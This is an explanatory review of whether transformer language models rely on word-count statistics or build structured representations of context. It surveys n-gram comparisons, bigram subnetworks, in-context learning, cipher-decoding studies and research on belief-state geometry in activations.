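# Next-Word Statistics or Structured Representations: What Transformer Language Models Compute

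## The two accounts and what they disagree about

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Nearly all the large ones, including those behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are transformers, a neural-network design that Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017. Developers train a transformer by having it predict each piece of an enormous collection of text from the pieces before it. The trained model usually writes the same way, one piece at a time.

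Researchers who agree on all of this still disagree about what happens in between. On the word-statistics account, the model mainly associates recent words with the next one. On the structured-representation account, it builds representations of the whole context, or of the situation the text describes, and predicts from those. Which account is right matters in practice. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg observe in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) that the crucial question is often whether a system that does well on the inputs people have tried has any chance of doing well on different ones.

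### From text to a prediction

A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into these tokens. The list of possible tokens, called the vocabulary, is fixed before training (*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, 2026) and typically has on the order of 100,000 entries (*Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks*, 2026). The pieces need not match the parts a linguist would identify. For example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and passes them to the model as the numbers 359, 71 and 66291 (Keller and Eisenmann, *Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026).

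Each of those numbers selects a vector (a long list of numbers) called the token's embedding. Training sets the values in these vectors, and tokens that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. The model also encodes each token's position, so it represents "a law book" and "a book law" differently.

From here on the model holds one running vector at every token position. Researchers call this vector the residual stream, and call its values at a particular layer and position activations. The body of the transformer is a stack of blocks, each of which computes something from the running vectors and adds the result to them.

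Within a block, attention moves information between positions. In the decoder-only design that chatbots use, information moves only from earlier positions to later ones. For each token, an attention head scores that token and every token before it, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the token's vector. If the token is "it", a head can put most of its weight on the noun that "it" refers to. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of "bat", whose vector may start out with features of both the animal and the sports equipment and lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier. A feed-forward layer then passes each position's vector separately through a small neural network.

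After the last block, the unembedding multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix to get one score per vocabulary entry. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. If zᵢ is the score of token i, its probability is exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all tokens j. The surrounding software draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

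This design doesn't settle which account is right. Attention gives each prediction access to everything in the context window, the text the model can take in at once, but training determines how the model uses that text.

### The chain rule

Write x₁, …, xₙ for the tokens of a text. Then

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

or, more briefly, the product over t of p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁). This is an identity of probability theory, and it holds for any distribution over texts whatsoever. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, accordingly call token-by-token generation statistically equivalent to generating the full document. A novelist who had the whole book worked out and then dictated it would also be producing one word after another, and the same formula would describe the dictation.

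The rule lets each factor use the whole context, since everything before xₜ is to the right of the bar. An n-gram model adds a limit by replacing each factor with p(xₜ | xₜ₋ₙ₊₁, …, xₜ₋₁), which involves only the last n−1 words, and estimates this probability by counting. Claude Shannon did this by hand for n = 2 in 1948. He opened a book at random, read until he met the current word and wrote down the word that followed, as Williamson recounts in *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026). Counting soon fails for longer runs of words because most of them have never occurred. For example, Google found no instance of "tickled an echidna" when Williamson was writing.

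Williamson's contrasting example is a page from an algebraic geometry textbook with one token hidden in the middle of a proof. A mathematician can see at once that the missing token names a point, but needs the previous page and some geometry to know which point. Williamson concludes that a system very good at next-token prediction "necessarily has some sort of understanding". The example supports a slightly weaker claim, that working out the geometry can improve prediction. It doesn't show whether a given model does this or relies on some simpler regularity in how proofs are written.

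Cao and Vempala's main theorem is similarly a guarantee about a model's outputs, and many kinds of internal mechanism could satisfy it. Training minimises the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), which scores one token at a time. They proved that this can preserve long-range structure in recurrent neural networks, an older design than the transformer. Minimising the loss at a suitable model size yields a model whose next k tokens no checking procedure of bounded size can reliably tell from real text after the same opening. The idea is that a successful checker could be used to correct the model's probabilities, which would lower the loss further.

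Cao and Vempala also point out that the chain rule does not account for how much computation each conditional probability takes. To complete "The prime factors of 49990139543 are", a model has to factor the number. A program free to compose the sentence in any order could pick the primes first and multiply them.

### Objective, output and mechanism

"It just predicts the next word" can refer to a model's training objective (what training rewards), its output (a distribution over one token, produced repeatedly) or its mechanism (how it computes that distribution from the context). The phrase is true of the pretraining objective and the output. People then apply it to the mechanism as well, but it doesn't explain how the model computes the distribution.

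In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) use the term "Redescription Fallacy" for concluding that a system lacks some capacity because its operations can be described in simpler terms. A piano can be described as a collection of hammers striking strings, but it still produces harmony. The conclusion also requires evidence that a system fitting the simpler description cannot have the capacity. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) separates debunking arguments that start from the training objective from those that start from the mechanism, since they need different evidence.

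Describing a model as a next-token predictor also explains little. In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) imagine one model for questions about baseball and another for baking advice. Both predict tokens, so token prediction cannot explain why the baseball model gives bad advice on whisking an egg. Sceptics are not the only people who use the description. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan, whom the paper quotes as its exponent, calls next-token prediction "an engineering fact" and adds that it suffices for solving previously unseen reasoning problems.

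Good output is no better evidence of how a model works than the slogan is. Li and colleagues point out that a program could predict tic-tac-toe positions perfectly from a table of move sequences, and it would be unhelpful to say that the program has a model of the game. An older version of the case is "Blockhead", the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine from 1981, which converses flawlessly by looking up answers its builders wrote in advance.

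Developers train the models people use for more than prediction. After pretraining, they adjust the same parameters by reinforcement learning. In one form, people rank sample responses, a second model learns to score responses as the rankers would, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. In another, the model attempts tasks with checkable answers, and training makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely. In *Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors*, McGoldrick (2026) compares two chess programs. One has learned which move a grandmaster would probably play, and the other picks the move most likely to win. Calling the second a "next-move predictor" would be odd, even though it too produces one move at a time.

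*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) notes that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, keep the architecture and token-by-token loop of ordinary language models. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) likewise observes that in products where software turns the model's text into actions and feeds the results back, each call to the model is still a next-token prediction. Researchers have to measure how far reinforcement learning alters the underlying mechanism.

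### Three meanings of "linear"

One sense of "linear" refers to the order in which a model emits tokens. This sense is at issue when researchers ask whether a model follows rules about word order or rules about the nested structure of sentences, and whether it prepares words beyond the next one.

In mathematics, a function f is linear if f(ax + by) = a·f(x) + b·f(y). Composing linear functions gives another linear function, so a purely linear network would gain nothing from depth. Transformer blocks contain many linear maps (strictly, affine maps, which also add a constant), but Williamson notes that they also contain fixed non-linear steps. The claim that "it's all just linear algebra" is therefore not quite right. The same definition applies to the question of how close a trained model's layers come to behaving linearly.

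A model can also store a concept as a direction in the space of its vectors. In a well-known example from word embeddings, adding the vector for "woman" to the vector for "king" and subtracting the vector for "man" gives a vector near "queen". This is usually what "linear" means in disputes over what a probe (a small classifier that researchers train on activations) can read out, in theories of how word statistics shape activations, and in the experiments on board games. A heavily non-linear network can still store concepts as directions. The network may not have created these directions itself, since Li and colleagues point out that plain co-occurrence counts, which record how often words appear near one another, already contain rough linear models of such things as gender and which capital belongs to which country.

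### Weak and strong versions

The weak version of the word-statistics account is that much of a model's behaviour comes from patterns in recent words and from narrow rules of thumb, and that any broader representation is patchy. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell takes a similar view in *Evidence For (and Against) Emergent World Models in LLM* (2025). She accepts that there is some evidence that transformers trained on narrow domains such as Othello have world models, which are internal representations of a domain's states and how they change. But she finds no strong evidence of them in language models generally, and she cites signs that these models' abilities rest on "bags of heuristics".

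On the strong version, a language model computes only associations between recent words and the next one, and anything else an observer decodes from the activations is a by-product of which words occur together. Few people defend it in those terms, but Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, comes close. He contrasts "word models" with "world models" and argues that predicting tokens cannot yield the structured representations that planning needs. Dubois describes and opposes this position in *From Tokens to States* (2026). In April 2026 LeCun told an audience that language models "fool us into thinking they are smart" by manipulating language, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

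People often use the phrase "stochastic parrots", from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), for the strong word-statistics account too, but it fits that account badly. Lin describes the phrase as shorthand for a broad critique of scale, data and social harm. The charge that models string words together without regard to meaning was only one part of that critique. A model could represent the grammar of a whole paragraph in detail without having any access to meaning, which would make it a parrot in that sense but also a counterexample to the strong account.

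The weak version of the other account is that, in at least some domains, a model has internal variables that track the context or the situation and have some effect on its output. Millière and Buckner's survey leans toward this view. They treat the idea that language models are mere Blockheads as a null hypothesis and argue that the evidence counts against it. They also report an argument from compression by the computer scientist Jacob Andreas. Text is evidence about whatever produced it, and encoding "2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17" as the first seven primes takes less space than storing the numbers one by one. By the same reasoning, representing the beliefs and circumstances behind a text may be an efficient way to predict it, though training need not find that solution.

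The strong version is that prediction generally goes through such a representation. Quanta Magazine reported in 2025 that the prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Ilya Sutskever and Chris Olah thought it obvious that language models contain a small-scale model of external reality. A network could contain such a model without using it for every prediction, and Li and colleagues define terms that capture this difference. They divide a network into an earlier part that turns the input into activations and a later part that turns activations into output. The activations contain a world model if some simple function, usually a linear one, can compute the state of the world from them. The world model is "learned" if no comparably simple function can compute that state directly from the input, and "emergent" if none can compute it from the output. It is "causal" if it determines some aspect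 of the output, and "causally complete" if it determines all of it. Li and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone will find a causally complete world model inside ChatGPT.

The strong versions part company on the following tests.

| Test | Strong word-statistics account | Strong structured-representation account |
|---|---|---|
| Change an early detail, keep the recent words | Next-token probabilities hardly move | They move whenever the detail alters the situation |
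| Arrive at one situation through two different wordings | Probabilities differ with the wording | Probabilities agree, apart from matters of style |
| Continue a sequence unlike any in training | Errors where familiar word patterns run out | Correct continuations while the domain's rules still hold |
| Read the situation from the activations | Simple functions of the words do equally well | Activations yield it where simple functions of the words do not |
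| Overwrite the represented situation during a run | No change, or damaged text | Text that fits the new situation |

Failing to find that a model plans ahead would not refute the structured-representation account, because the model could represent the present situation fully without representing any later words. But the strong word-statistics account would be hard to reconcile with evidence that a model represents a word well before producing it and that this representation shapes the words leading up to it.

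The weak versions of the two accounts can both be true. Li and colleagues think many networks might combine a world model with assorted heuristics, and they cite work on an Othello-playing transformer that seems to do this. For a mixed system, the useful question is how much of the behaviour each part explains, and on which inputs.

### Why the Markov-chain description settles nothing

In a Markov chain, the next state depends only on the current one. In the textbook example for language, the state is the last word, which gives Shannon's two-word model. The claim that "language models are Markov chains" therefore sounds like a proven version of the strong word-statistics account.

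*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) proves that any autoregressive model (one that generates each token from those before it) with a vocabulary of T tokens and a window of K tokens is equivalent to a Markov chain. The chain's states are all the sequences of up to K tokens. Each step appends a token and, once the window is full, drops the oldest. The Markov property holds automatically because the state includes everything the model receives. Zekri and colleagues deliberately leave the network's internal structure open, so their proof does not settle which account is right.

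The paper's own toy example, a small network trained on 0s and 1s, illustrates this. Each digit depends on whether the previous three add up to an even number. With two tokens and a window of three, there are 14 states. A program that stored the answers for all eight three-digit windows would give the same transition probabilities from those windows as a program that did the addition.

A full-size model cannot store its whole transition table. Zekri and colleagues put GPT-3's training data at 500 billion tokens and the number of non-zero entries in its table at about 10⁹⁶³². The training text can cover only a tiny fraction of those entries, so the network must compute the rest using some rule that generalises. The two accounts disagree about whether that rule uses patterns in recent words or a representation of the situation, and the Markov chain is the same in both cases.

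Dubois starts from the same state but reaches the opposite conclusion, that every autoregressive language model is a special case of a world model. He treats the token sequence as the state of a world, choosing a token as an action, and appending it as the transition. But a two-word model that ignores all but the last word also fits this definition, so the result doesn't support the structured-representation account, just as the Markov theorem doesn't count against it. Dubois also claims that tokens are only the interface and that the representation of the world is in the activations. This claim is more substantive because it relies on experiments that could have contradicted it.

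## How far simple word statistics reproduce a model's outputs

If a language model mainly associates recent words with the next one, tables of word counts should reproduce many of its predictions. Several groups have tested this, and the counts match the models' predictions surprisingly well.

### Predicting by counting

Suppose the whole training text is six sentences: "Paris is the biggest city in France", "Lyon is a big city in France", "London is the biggest city in England", "She was born in London", "He works in London" and "They met in London". A bigram model predicts each word from the one before it. The word "in" occurs six times, and "London" follows it three times, "France" twice and "England" once, so

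p(London | in) = 3/6, p(France | in) = 2/6, p(England | in) = 1/6.

A trigram model predicts the next word from the previous two. "City in" occurs three times, twice before "France" and once before "England", so p(France | city in) = 2/3 and p(England | city in) = 1/3. The probability of "London" drops to zero.

For the prompt "London is the biggest city in", the bigram model's first choice for the next word is "London" and the trigram model's is "France". Both are wrong because the answer depends on the first word, "London", which is too far back for either model to use. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) uses the same opening to show how a 3-gram model loses the context.

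A model that used the last six words would get it right, since the training text contains that exact run. But if the opening were "London, which the Romans founded, is the biggest city in", the last six words would be "founded, is the biggest city in", which never occurs in the training text. The usual remedy is back-off, which uses the longest run of recent words that does occur there. Here that run is "is the biggest city in", after which France and England are equally likely. A bigger training text helps only to a limited extent, and *Deep Learning for Physicists* puts the largest realistic n at 4 or 5.

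### Rules chosen with hindsight

Back-off is one fixed rule, but Nguyen (2024) tried a family of several hundred in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*. Each rule uses up to seven recent tokens and keeps each one, drops it or treats it as a wildcard. For a text ending "the tired dog", one rule counts what followed that phrase in the training text. Another drops "tired" and counts what followed "the dog". A third treats "tired" as a wildcard and counts what followed "the", any one word, and "dog".

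Nguyen trained a transformer with 160 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories that GPT-4 wrote, and ran it on 100 stories held back from training. At each token, Nguyen computed the prediction of every rule, kept the rule that came closest to the model's own prediction, and checked whether the two had the same top choice. They did in 79% of cases. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on Wikipedia, the figure was 68%. In one story, for example, both the model and its closest rule predicted "play" after "Roxy loved to". That rule counted what had followed a full stop, any one word, and "loved to". (The story went on with "climb".)

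This procedure picks a rule separately for each token, and only after the model has made its prediction. The 79% therefore means that some rule in a large family agrees with the model. It doesn't let anyone forecast the model's next prediction, because nothing specifies in advance which rule will fit. Nguyen is explicit about this and calls the result a description, not an explanation. Nguyen's other results show how much the hindsight is worth:

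| Rules allowed | TinyStories | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Back-off, fixed in advance | 56.7% | 43.9% |
| Unbroken runs of recent tokens, best one picked afterwards | 65.2% | 52.7% |
| The same, but rules may also drop tokens | 71.2% | 59.0% |
| The same, but rules may also use wildcards | 78.9% | 67.7% |

The first two rows use the same kind of counts, but only the first is a forecast. The second is about nine points higher entirely because its choice was made afterwards.

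A large enough family of rules could match any top prediction. If it had one rule for every word in the vocabulary, each predicting its own word with certainty, the best rule's top choice would always agree with the model's, and the agreement would be uninformative. Nguyen guarded against this by also measuring the variational distance between the full distributions. This is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, and it ranges from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they have no overlap. On TinyStories, the average distance to the best rule fell from 0.74 with one token of context to 0.27 with seven, so the richer rules fit better. But a distance of 0.27 means that, on average, over a quarter of the probability is on different words.

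Nguyen's method selects whichever of several hundred counting rules best matches the model's prediction, so it would often record a match even for a model that kept track of who was doing what in a story. Nguyen also thinks it "intuitively clear" that leading models go well beyond such rules, and gives the example of writing a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics.

Counts can also cover the entire preceding text instead of seven tokens. A model that minimised its training loss perfectly would reproduce these counts exactly. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, compared them with the predictions of Pythia, a family of research models with up to 12 billion parameters and a public training set. The test contexts came from that training set, in a sample that balanced short and long contexts, and rare and common ones. For 20%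 of the contexts, the predictions matched the counts almost perfectly, with a distance of at most 0.0056. The rest included a long tail of contexts where the two differed greatly.

Only some of that mismatch is random variation between training runs. Izzo also compared models of the same size trained from different random starting points. The larger models differed less from others of their size than from the counts, so training led them to similar predictions that didn't match the counts. That could reflect useful generalisation or a shortcoming of the transformer, and the comparison doesn't show which. The counts also give no predictions for new contexts.

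### Frequency, five-word runs and similarity

A stricter test fits one formula to all of a model's predictions at once. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, did this for 1,418 model instances, most of them snapshots of models partway through training. The models ranged from 14 million to 12 billion parameters and included transformers and two newer architectures, Mamba and RWKV. The test words came from web sentences that were in none of the models' training data.

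For each snapshot they fitted a linear regression with three inputs:

log p(word | context) ≈ b₀ + b₁ · log frequency + b₂ · log 5-gram probability + b₃ · similarity

Frequency is how common the word is overall. The 5-gram probability comes from counts with back-off. Similarity measures how close the word's embedding is to the average embedding of the words before it, so "pilot" would score higher than "baker" in a sentence about airports. The weights b₀ to b₃ are the same in every case. R², the measure of fit, is the share of the variation in the model's log-probabilities that the formula accounts for.

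All the models went through the same phases. First the weights on word frequency and similarity rose sharply, while the 5-gram weight dipped slightly below zero. Then the frequency weight fell and the 5-gram weight rose. Finally the weights began to settle. A separate analysis of simple correlations showed the same progression in more detail. The models' predictions came to resemble single-word frequencies first, then bigrams, then trigrams, and so on up to 5-grams. Larger models moved further away from the shorter n-grams.

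R² peaked at between 0.86 and 0.98, depending on the model. The peak came early in training, when word frequency had the most influence and the models had learned little beyond which words are common. The "up to 98% of the variance" in the paper's abstract refers to this early peak, not to finished models. After the peak, the fit dropped sharply and then levelled off in models with fewer than about half a billion parameters. It dropped most in the largest Pythia models, but even there R² never fell below 0.5 after the first few dozen training steps (slightly more steps in the two smallest models). The results barely changed on held-out words or with counts from a different body of text.

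Accounting for half the variation with three numbers is impressive and supports the weak version of the word-statistics account, but it is much weaker evidence for the strong version. As Michaelov and colleagues point out, common words are by definition likely to occur again, and coherent text tends to use related words near each other. The outputs of any good predictor will therefore correlate with all three numbers, even if it works from a detailed representation of the situation. To infer a mechanism from an R² of one half, we would need to know how well the same formula fits a predictor of that kind.

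The test words also appeared in isolated sentences, so a model's ability to use clues from earlier paragraphs could hardly have affected the result.

The three inputs' fit to the largest models' predictions fell the most during the phase when these models began to outperform smaller ones on standard benchmarks. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the largest models' predictions were starting to reflect more complex cues. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) likewise concludes that smaller models are more prone to memorising n-gram statistics. Removing duplicate documents from the training text made Pythia's predictions less like 5-gram scores, and the effect was weaker in the larger models. In the regression, however, larger models ended up with a higher 5-gram weight and a lower frequency weight than smaller ones.

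### Word pairs inside the network

The evidence so far concerns outputs, but Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, looked for word statistics in the parameters themselves. In trained Pythia and GPT-2 models, they searched for a small set of parameters that would still produce bigram predictions when all the others, except the embeddings and unembedding, were set to zero. In every model they found such a set, with predictions that correlated with real bigram statistics at above 0.95. The fit stopped improving at about 10 million parameters, whatever the size of the model. In the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, 0.17% of the parameters were enough to reach a correlation of 0.96. The largest share of the selected parameters was in the first feed-forward layer, which helps turn a representation of the current token into an initial prediction of the next one.

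A search like this can find patterns that a network doesn't use. Chang and Bergen also found bigram subnetworks in untrained networks with random parameters, although the fit was worse. They got stronger evidence by deleting the subnetwork and keeping everything else. The model then began repeating a single common token, while deleting a random set of parameters of the same size and layout had almost no effect.

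These models contain something like a bigram table and depend on it. But the complete models' predictions are much less bigram-like than the subnetwork's. Their correlation with bigram predictions was 0.74 for the smallest Pythia model in the study and 0.63 for the largest. The subnetwork also remained long after the model's overall predictions had moved away from bigrams. This suggests that the rest of the network corrects a crude first guess, but the experiment doesn't show whether it uses longer word patterns or a representation of the situation to do so.

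### Counting within the prompt

N-gram statistics can also come from the prompt. In *In-Context Language Learning*, Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024) generated artificial languages from random finite automata, which are simple machines that move among a handful of states and emit a symbol with each move. Each test sequence contained 10 to 20 strings from an automaton the model had never encountered. Counts from the training data were therefore of little use, and the model had to learn the new language from the prompt to predict the next symbol well.

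Transformers did this better than the other architectures in the study, but their predictions resembled those based on counting more than the automaton's true probabilities. On the distance measure that Nguyen used, a large transformer's predictions were on average 0.21 from those of a 3-gram model that counted within the prompt and 0.36 from the true probabilities. They were 0.16 from those of a small network that received only the prompt's counts for runs of up to three symbols and learned how to weight them.

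Akyürek and colleagues also found a plausible mechanism. In one transformer, an attention head in the fifth layer attended to the symbols that had followed earlier occurrences of the prompt's last two symbols, such as "nh". It did not seem to favour symbols that the automaton had emitted from its current state, which one might expect it to do if the model were working out the automaton. Building heads like this into models of ordinary text reduced perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, by up to 6.7%, so the mechanism is useful outside artificial languages too.

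This is some of the best evidence for the word-statistics account, because the outputs and the attention pattern agree. However, Akyürek and colleagues also trained probes to judge from the activations whether the automaton had been in the same state at two different points, and the probes did better on transformers than on the other architectures. The activations of a model that predicts much like a 3-gram counter therefore carried some information about the hidden state, which the outputs alone could not have revealed. But recent symbols are a clue to the state, so the probes may have picked up little more than those symbols.

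### Probable answers come more easily

If word statistics strongly influence a model, they should affect its performance even on tasks where they are irrelevant. One such task is decoding a shift cipher, in which every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The same decoding procedure works whether or not the hidden sentence is a likely one. Yet McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) found in *Embers of Autoregression* that GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the answer was a probable sequence of words and only 13% when it was improbable.

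Their explanation starts from Bayes' rule:

p(output | input) ∝ p(input | output) · p(output)

The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate answer fits the coded message, and the second measures how probable that answer is as a piece of text. In a deterministic task, the first factor should be zero for every answer except the correct one, which would make the second irrelevant. But if the model's estimate of the first factor is imprecise, several answers remain possible, and the model tends to choose the more probable text. GPT-4's mistakes fit this pattern. It decoded "chanted" as "changed" in a sentence about names that "were chanted for security reasons". It also once decoded a sentence about a university professor as "To be or not to be" when the cipher used a shift of ten places, which is rare online.

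The later version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), covers five models and eleven tasks. GPT-4 reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the answer was a probable sentence and 53% when it wasn't. It also did better on common tasks than on equally simple rare ones. For example, when decoding shift ciphers, it got at least half the messages right for the three shifts that are most common online (1, 3 and 13 places) and fewer than 3% for any other. Claude 3 did well on some of the rare shifts, so the models differed in how much they depended on familiarity.

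These results show that word probability affects the answers, but not that it produces them. GPT-4 still got 53% of the improbable reversals right, which associations between neighbouring words explain poorly. McCoy and colleagues claim only that some tasks are harder for language models than others, not that models can't do them. They also expect any system that models the distribution of text to be sensitive to the probability of word sequences. A model with a rich representation of the situation and an imperfect decoding procedure would make the same kind of mistake.

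Training for reasoning reduced the effect without removing it. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o1. The model did nearly as well on rare tasks as on common ones. For example, it scored 99.9% at forming acronyms from the second letter of each word and 100% with the first letter. But its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable, and it tended to write more intermediate steps when the answer was improbable. The preview dates from September 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often today's models would fail.

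### From similar outputs to a mechanism

*On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) argues that a language model's "reasoning" is only a feature of its output's format, not of the system's underlying logic. But by the same argument, a model whose output looks like n-gram statistics may not be using n-gram statistics to produce it.

Average agreement is a poor measure of whether a model keeps track of a text, because most words are easy to predict from the few words before them. Two contracts might both contain the phrase "the cost of repairs falls on the", even though the first page of one makes the landlord responsible for repairs and the first page of the other makes the tenant responsible. Any rule that uses only the last seven words makes the same prediction for both contracts, so it must be wrong about at least one. But if only five words in a 500-word contract depend on earlier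 clauses in this way, a counting model could get all five wrong and still agree with a perfect reader on 99% of the words.

Nguyen's percentages and the regression's R² both pool easy and hard words. Izzo shows that pooling can hide large differences between cases. The average loss fell smoothly, but agreement with the counts ranged from near-perfect in some cases to almost none in others. Izzo did not test whether the mismatches were the words that require reasoning, so that link remains a conjecture.

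The small size of the models tested is another reason for caution. The largest models in the direct comparisons with word counts had 12 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards, and Chang and Bergen stopped at about one billion. Michaelov and colleagues' Mamba and RWKV models had fewer than 170 million. Most of these models had also only been pretrained, without the reinforcement learning used to train today's chatbots. The effect of size is mixed across studies. The three-input formula fits the largest models least well, and the larger Pythia models behave less like bigram models than the smaller ones do. But when Nguyen compared TinyStories models with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, the best rule matched the model's top choice about 78% of the time in both.

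## What theory predicts about activations from the training data

Very different mechanisms can produce the same outputs, so a more demanding test of a theory is to predict a model's activations from the training data before examining them. Two theories allow such predictions. One starts from the information an ideal predictor must retain about the text so far. The other starts from how often pairs of words appear near each other, and it explains some of the most map-like structures in language models without assuming that the models infer anything about the particular text they are processing.

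### What an ideal predictor has to remember

Suppose a machine is in one of two hidden states, A or B, and prints one letter at each step. In state A it prints x with probability 0.8 and y with probability 0.2, and in state B these probabilities are reversed. After each letter, the machine switches states with probability 0.1. It is equally likely to start in either state, and a predictor sees only the letters. The first four rows below give the probability that the machine is in state A.

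| | Text so far: x x | Text so far: y x |
|---|---|---|
| After the first letter | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| After a possible switch | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| After the second letter | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| After another possible switch | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| Probability that the next letter is x | 0.70 | 0.54 |

Both texts end in x, but the best predictions differ. A bigram model, which uses only the last letter, would give 0.64 in both cases. A trigram model would get both right but fail when the context is one letter longer. The correct figure is 0.72 after "x x x" and 0.66 after "y x x", but a trigram model gives the same prediction for both. The effect of an old letter shrinks with each step but never quite disappears, so no fixed window gives exactly the right answer.

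A predictor doesn't have to store the whole text, though. The probability of state A is a single number, and it sums up everything that the past letters reveal about the future ones. This is the belief state: the probability distribution over the hidden states, given the tokens so far. Researchers call a machine of this kind a hidden Markov model, and the same rule updates the belief state for any of them. Write the current belief state as a row of probabilities η. Let Tₓ be a table whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that a machine in state i prints x and moves to state j. After the predictor sees x, the new belief state is

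η′ = ηTₓ / (sum of the entries of ηTₓ)

In the example, Tₓ has the rows (0.72, 0.08) and (0.02, 0.18). Multiplying the starting probabilities (0.5, 0.5) by Tₓ gives (0.37, 0.13), which rescales to (0.74, 0.26), the probabilities of A and B after one x and a possible switch.

A predictor therefore has to know how the machine works and also keep working out which state it is in. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) predicts from this that a transformer trained on the output of a hidden Markov model should encode the belief states in its activations, even though it never sees the hidden states during training.

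### Looking for belief states

Shai and colleagues' first test used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and generates text from three letters. Each belief state is three probabilities that sum to one, so one can draw it as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about the hidden state. Plotting the belief states for every possible text gives a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. They trained a small transformer on Mess3 text and recorded its final residual-stream vectors, which had 64 numbers each. They then used linear regression to find the two-dimensional slice of those vectors that best matched the correct belief states, and the fractal appeared in that slice.

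Several controls suggest that the regression didn't create the fractal. The fractal emerged gradually during training, and a regression fitted to 20% of the inputs reproduced it on the other 80%. When Shai and colleagues shuffled which belief state went with which input, the regression put every point at the centre of the triangle.

The experiment shows that a linear map can recover the probability of each hidden state from the activations in fine detail. The fractal itself comes from the process and Bayes' rule. For Mess3, the recovery is less surprising than it sounds, because different belief states give different next-token probabilities, so any model that predicts Mess3 well must carry equivalent information by its last layer.

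Shai and colleagues also tested a process that generates two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and then repeats. When the position in the cycle is known, the second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first bit was, but the first bit is still needed to predict the third. Many of the process's 36 belief states have the same next-token probabilities, so a model that represented only those probabilities would not distinguish those states.

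The transformer kept these belief states apart. No single layer represented all of them, but a linear regression on all the layers together recovered the full set. The final layer represented them poorly, which fits the theory, since distinctions that don't affect the next token can drop out before the output. Shai and colleagues found that the distances between pairs of recovered states matched the distances between the true belief states well (R² = 0.95) and the distances between next-token probabilities poorly (R² = 0.31). This comparison somewhat favours belief states, because the regression was fitted to them, but a linear map could not have separated states that the activations had merged.

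Training on the next token could produce this because a distinction that doesn't affect the next token may affect later ones, which the model also has to predict. Recurrent networks carry a running summary from token to token and can't look back. According to existing theory, that summary must hold all the information the past contains about the future for the network to predict as well as possible. A transformer can look back at earlier positions, so Shai and colleagues offer the same claim about transformers only as a hypothesis. They also cite a transformer whose weights a researcher set by hand. It solves the three-bit task perfectly without encoding the belief states linearly, so the task doesn't require the linear encoding that training produced. They did not test whether the trained network uses the belief states to make its predictions.

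### How attention stands in for step-by-step updating

Each belief state depends on the one before it, so the natural way to compute it is one token at a time. Attention handles all the earlier positions at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, asked what the best approximation would be for a mechanism that can only add up separate contributions from earlier tokens. Their answer is to start with the long-run probability of each hidden state and add one correction per token:

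P(state) + Σₛ [P(state | token at position s) − P(state)]

In the two-state machine, this sum is nearly right for some sequences and too high for others. The long-run probability of A is 0.5. An x one step back raises it by 0.24, and an x two steps back raises it by 0.19, because the effect is multiplied by 0.8 with each further step. That 0.8 is an eigenvalue of the machine's table of switching probabilities, and it measures how quickly old evidence fades. After "y x" the sum is 0.55, close to the correct 0.57. After "x x" it is 0.93 instead of 0.84, because the sum treats the two x's as independent evidence when they partly overlap. After "x x x" it reaches 1.09, which is not a valid probability, so something has to correct the total afterwards.

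Piotrowski and colleagues found this division between attention and the feed-forward layer in one-layer transformers trained on versions of Mess3. The attention weights barely depended on which letters were in the text and fell off exponentially with distance, at about the rate the theory predicts. The vectors that attention moved between positions pointed toward the corners of a triangle, one corner for each letter. Between attention and the feed-forward layer, the activations formed a fractal that differed from that of the belief states and resembled the one the additive formula produces. The feed-forward layer then bent this fractal into the shape of the belief states. The match was close in the middle of the range of settings they tried and looser toward the ends.

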